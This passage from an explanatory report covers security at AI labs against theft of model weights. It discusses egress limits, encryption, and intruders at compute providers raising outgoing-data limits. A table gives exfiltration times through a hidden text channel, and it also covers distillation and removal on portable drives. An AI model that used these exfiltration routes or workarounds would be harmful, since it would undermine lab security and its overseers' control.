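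OpenAI has published less about theft specifically. Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models* reports that OpenAI's defences include egress controls. Neither company's description gives the size of the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how many days it would delay a theft.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption and tighter access controls for the checkpoints of Astra-based models. The company also restricted Astra's use at first, then made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. These measures separate models to some degree, but each model may not have its own keys and team.

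Much of this work was a response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company used its two-week training pause to add isolation, network controls and monitoring. OpenAI wanted to contain its models, but the same barriers should slow a human thief.

Companies that rent computing to labs may be able to get around some of these controls. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a lab's weights are no more secure than its computing providers. For example, if a provider runs the network equipment that enforces a limit on outgoing data, an intruder at the provider might be able to raise the limit without breaking into the lab.

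### What still gets out

Most of a lab's other secrets are far smaller than its weights, so limits on outgoing data barely slow their theft. The hidden text channel in Brown and colleagues' example carries 600 megabytes a day, and the table shows what a thief could send through it.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 3.6 TB | 16 years |
| The weights, shrunk 32-fold | 113 GB | 6 months |
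| Ten million lines of code | 400 MB | 16 hours |
| A five-page research note | 15 KB | 2 seconds |

Even if a lab made the channel a thousand times slower, an intruder could still send out the research note in under an hour. To protect code and ideas, the lab has to rely on restricting who can read them and on finding intruders quickly.

A thief can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking the weights, by training another model on its answers. According to the August commentary, Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement in risky skills. At ten pages each, those transcripts would take up only 300 megabytes. Brown and colleagues note that the resulting model is usually much worse than the original. Anthropic expects that blocking this route will make stealing the weights more attractive.

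Egress limits don't stop information from leaving on paper or on a drive. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an engineer who walked out of Google with more than 500 documents about its chip designs. A two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so an employee who could copy decrypted weights onto one would need minutes or hours instead of months. Encryption makes a drive stolen from a server useless without the key, but it can't protect a copy made after decryption. To keep such copies from being made and carried out, the lab needs machines that can't write to portable drives, a second person who checks each copy, and guards who search people on the way out.
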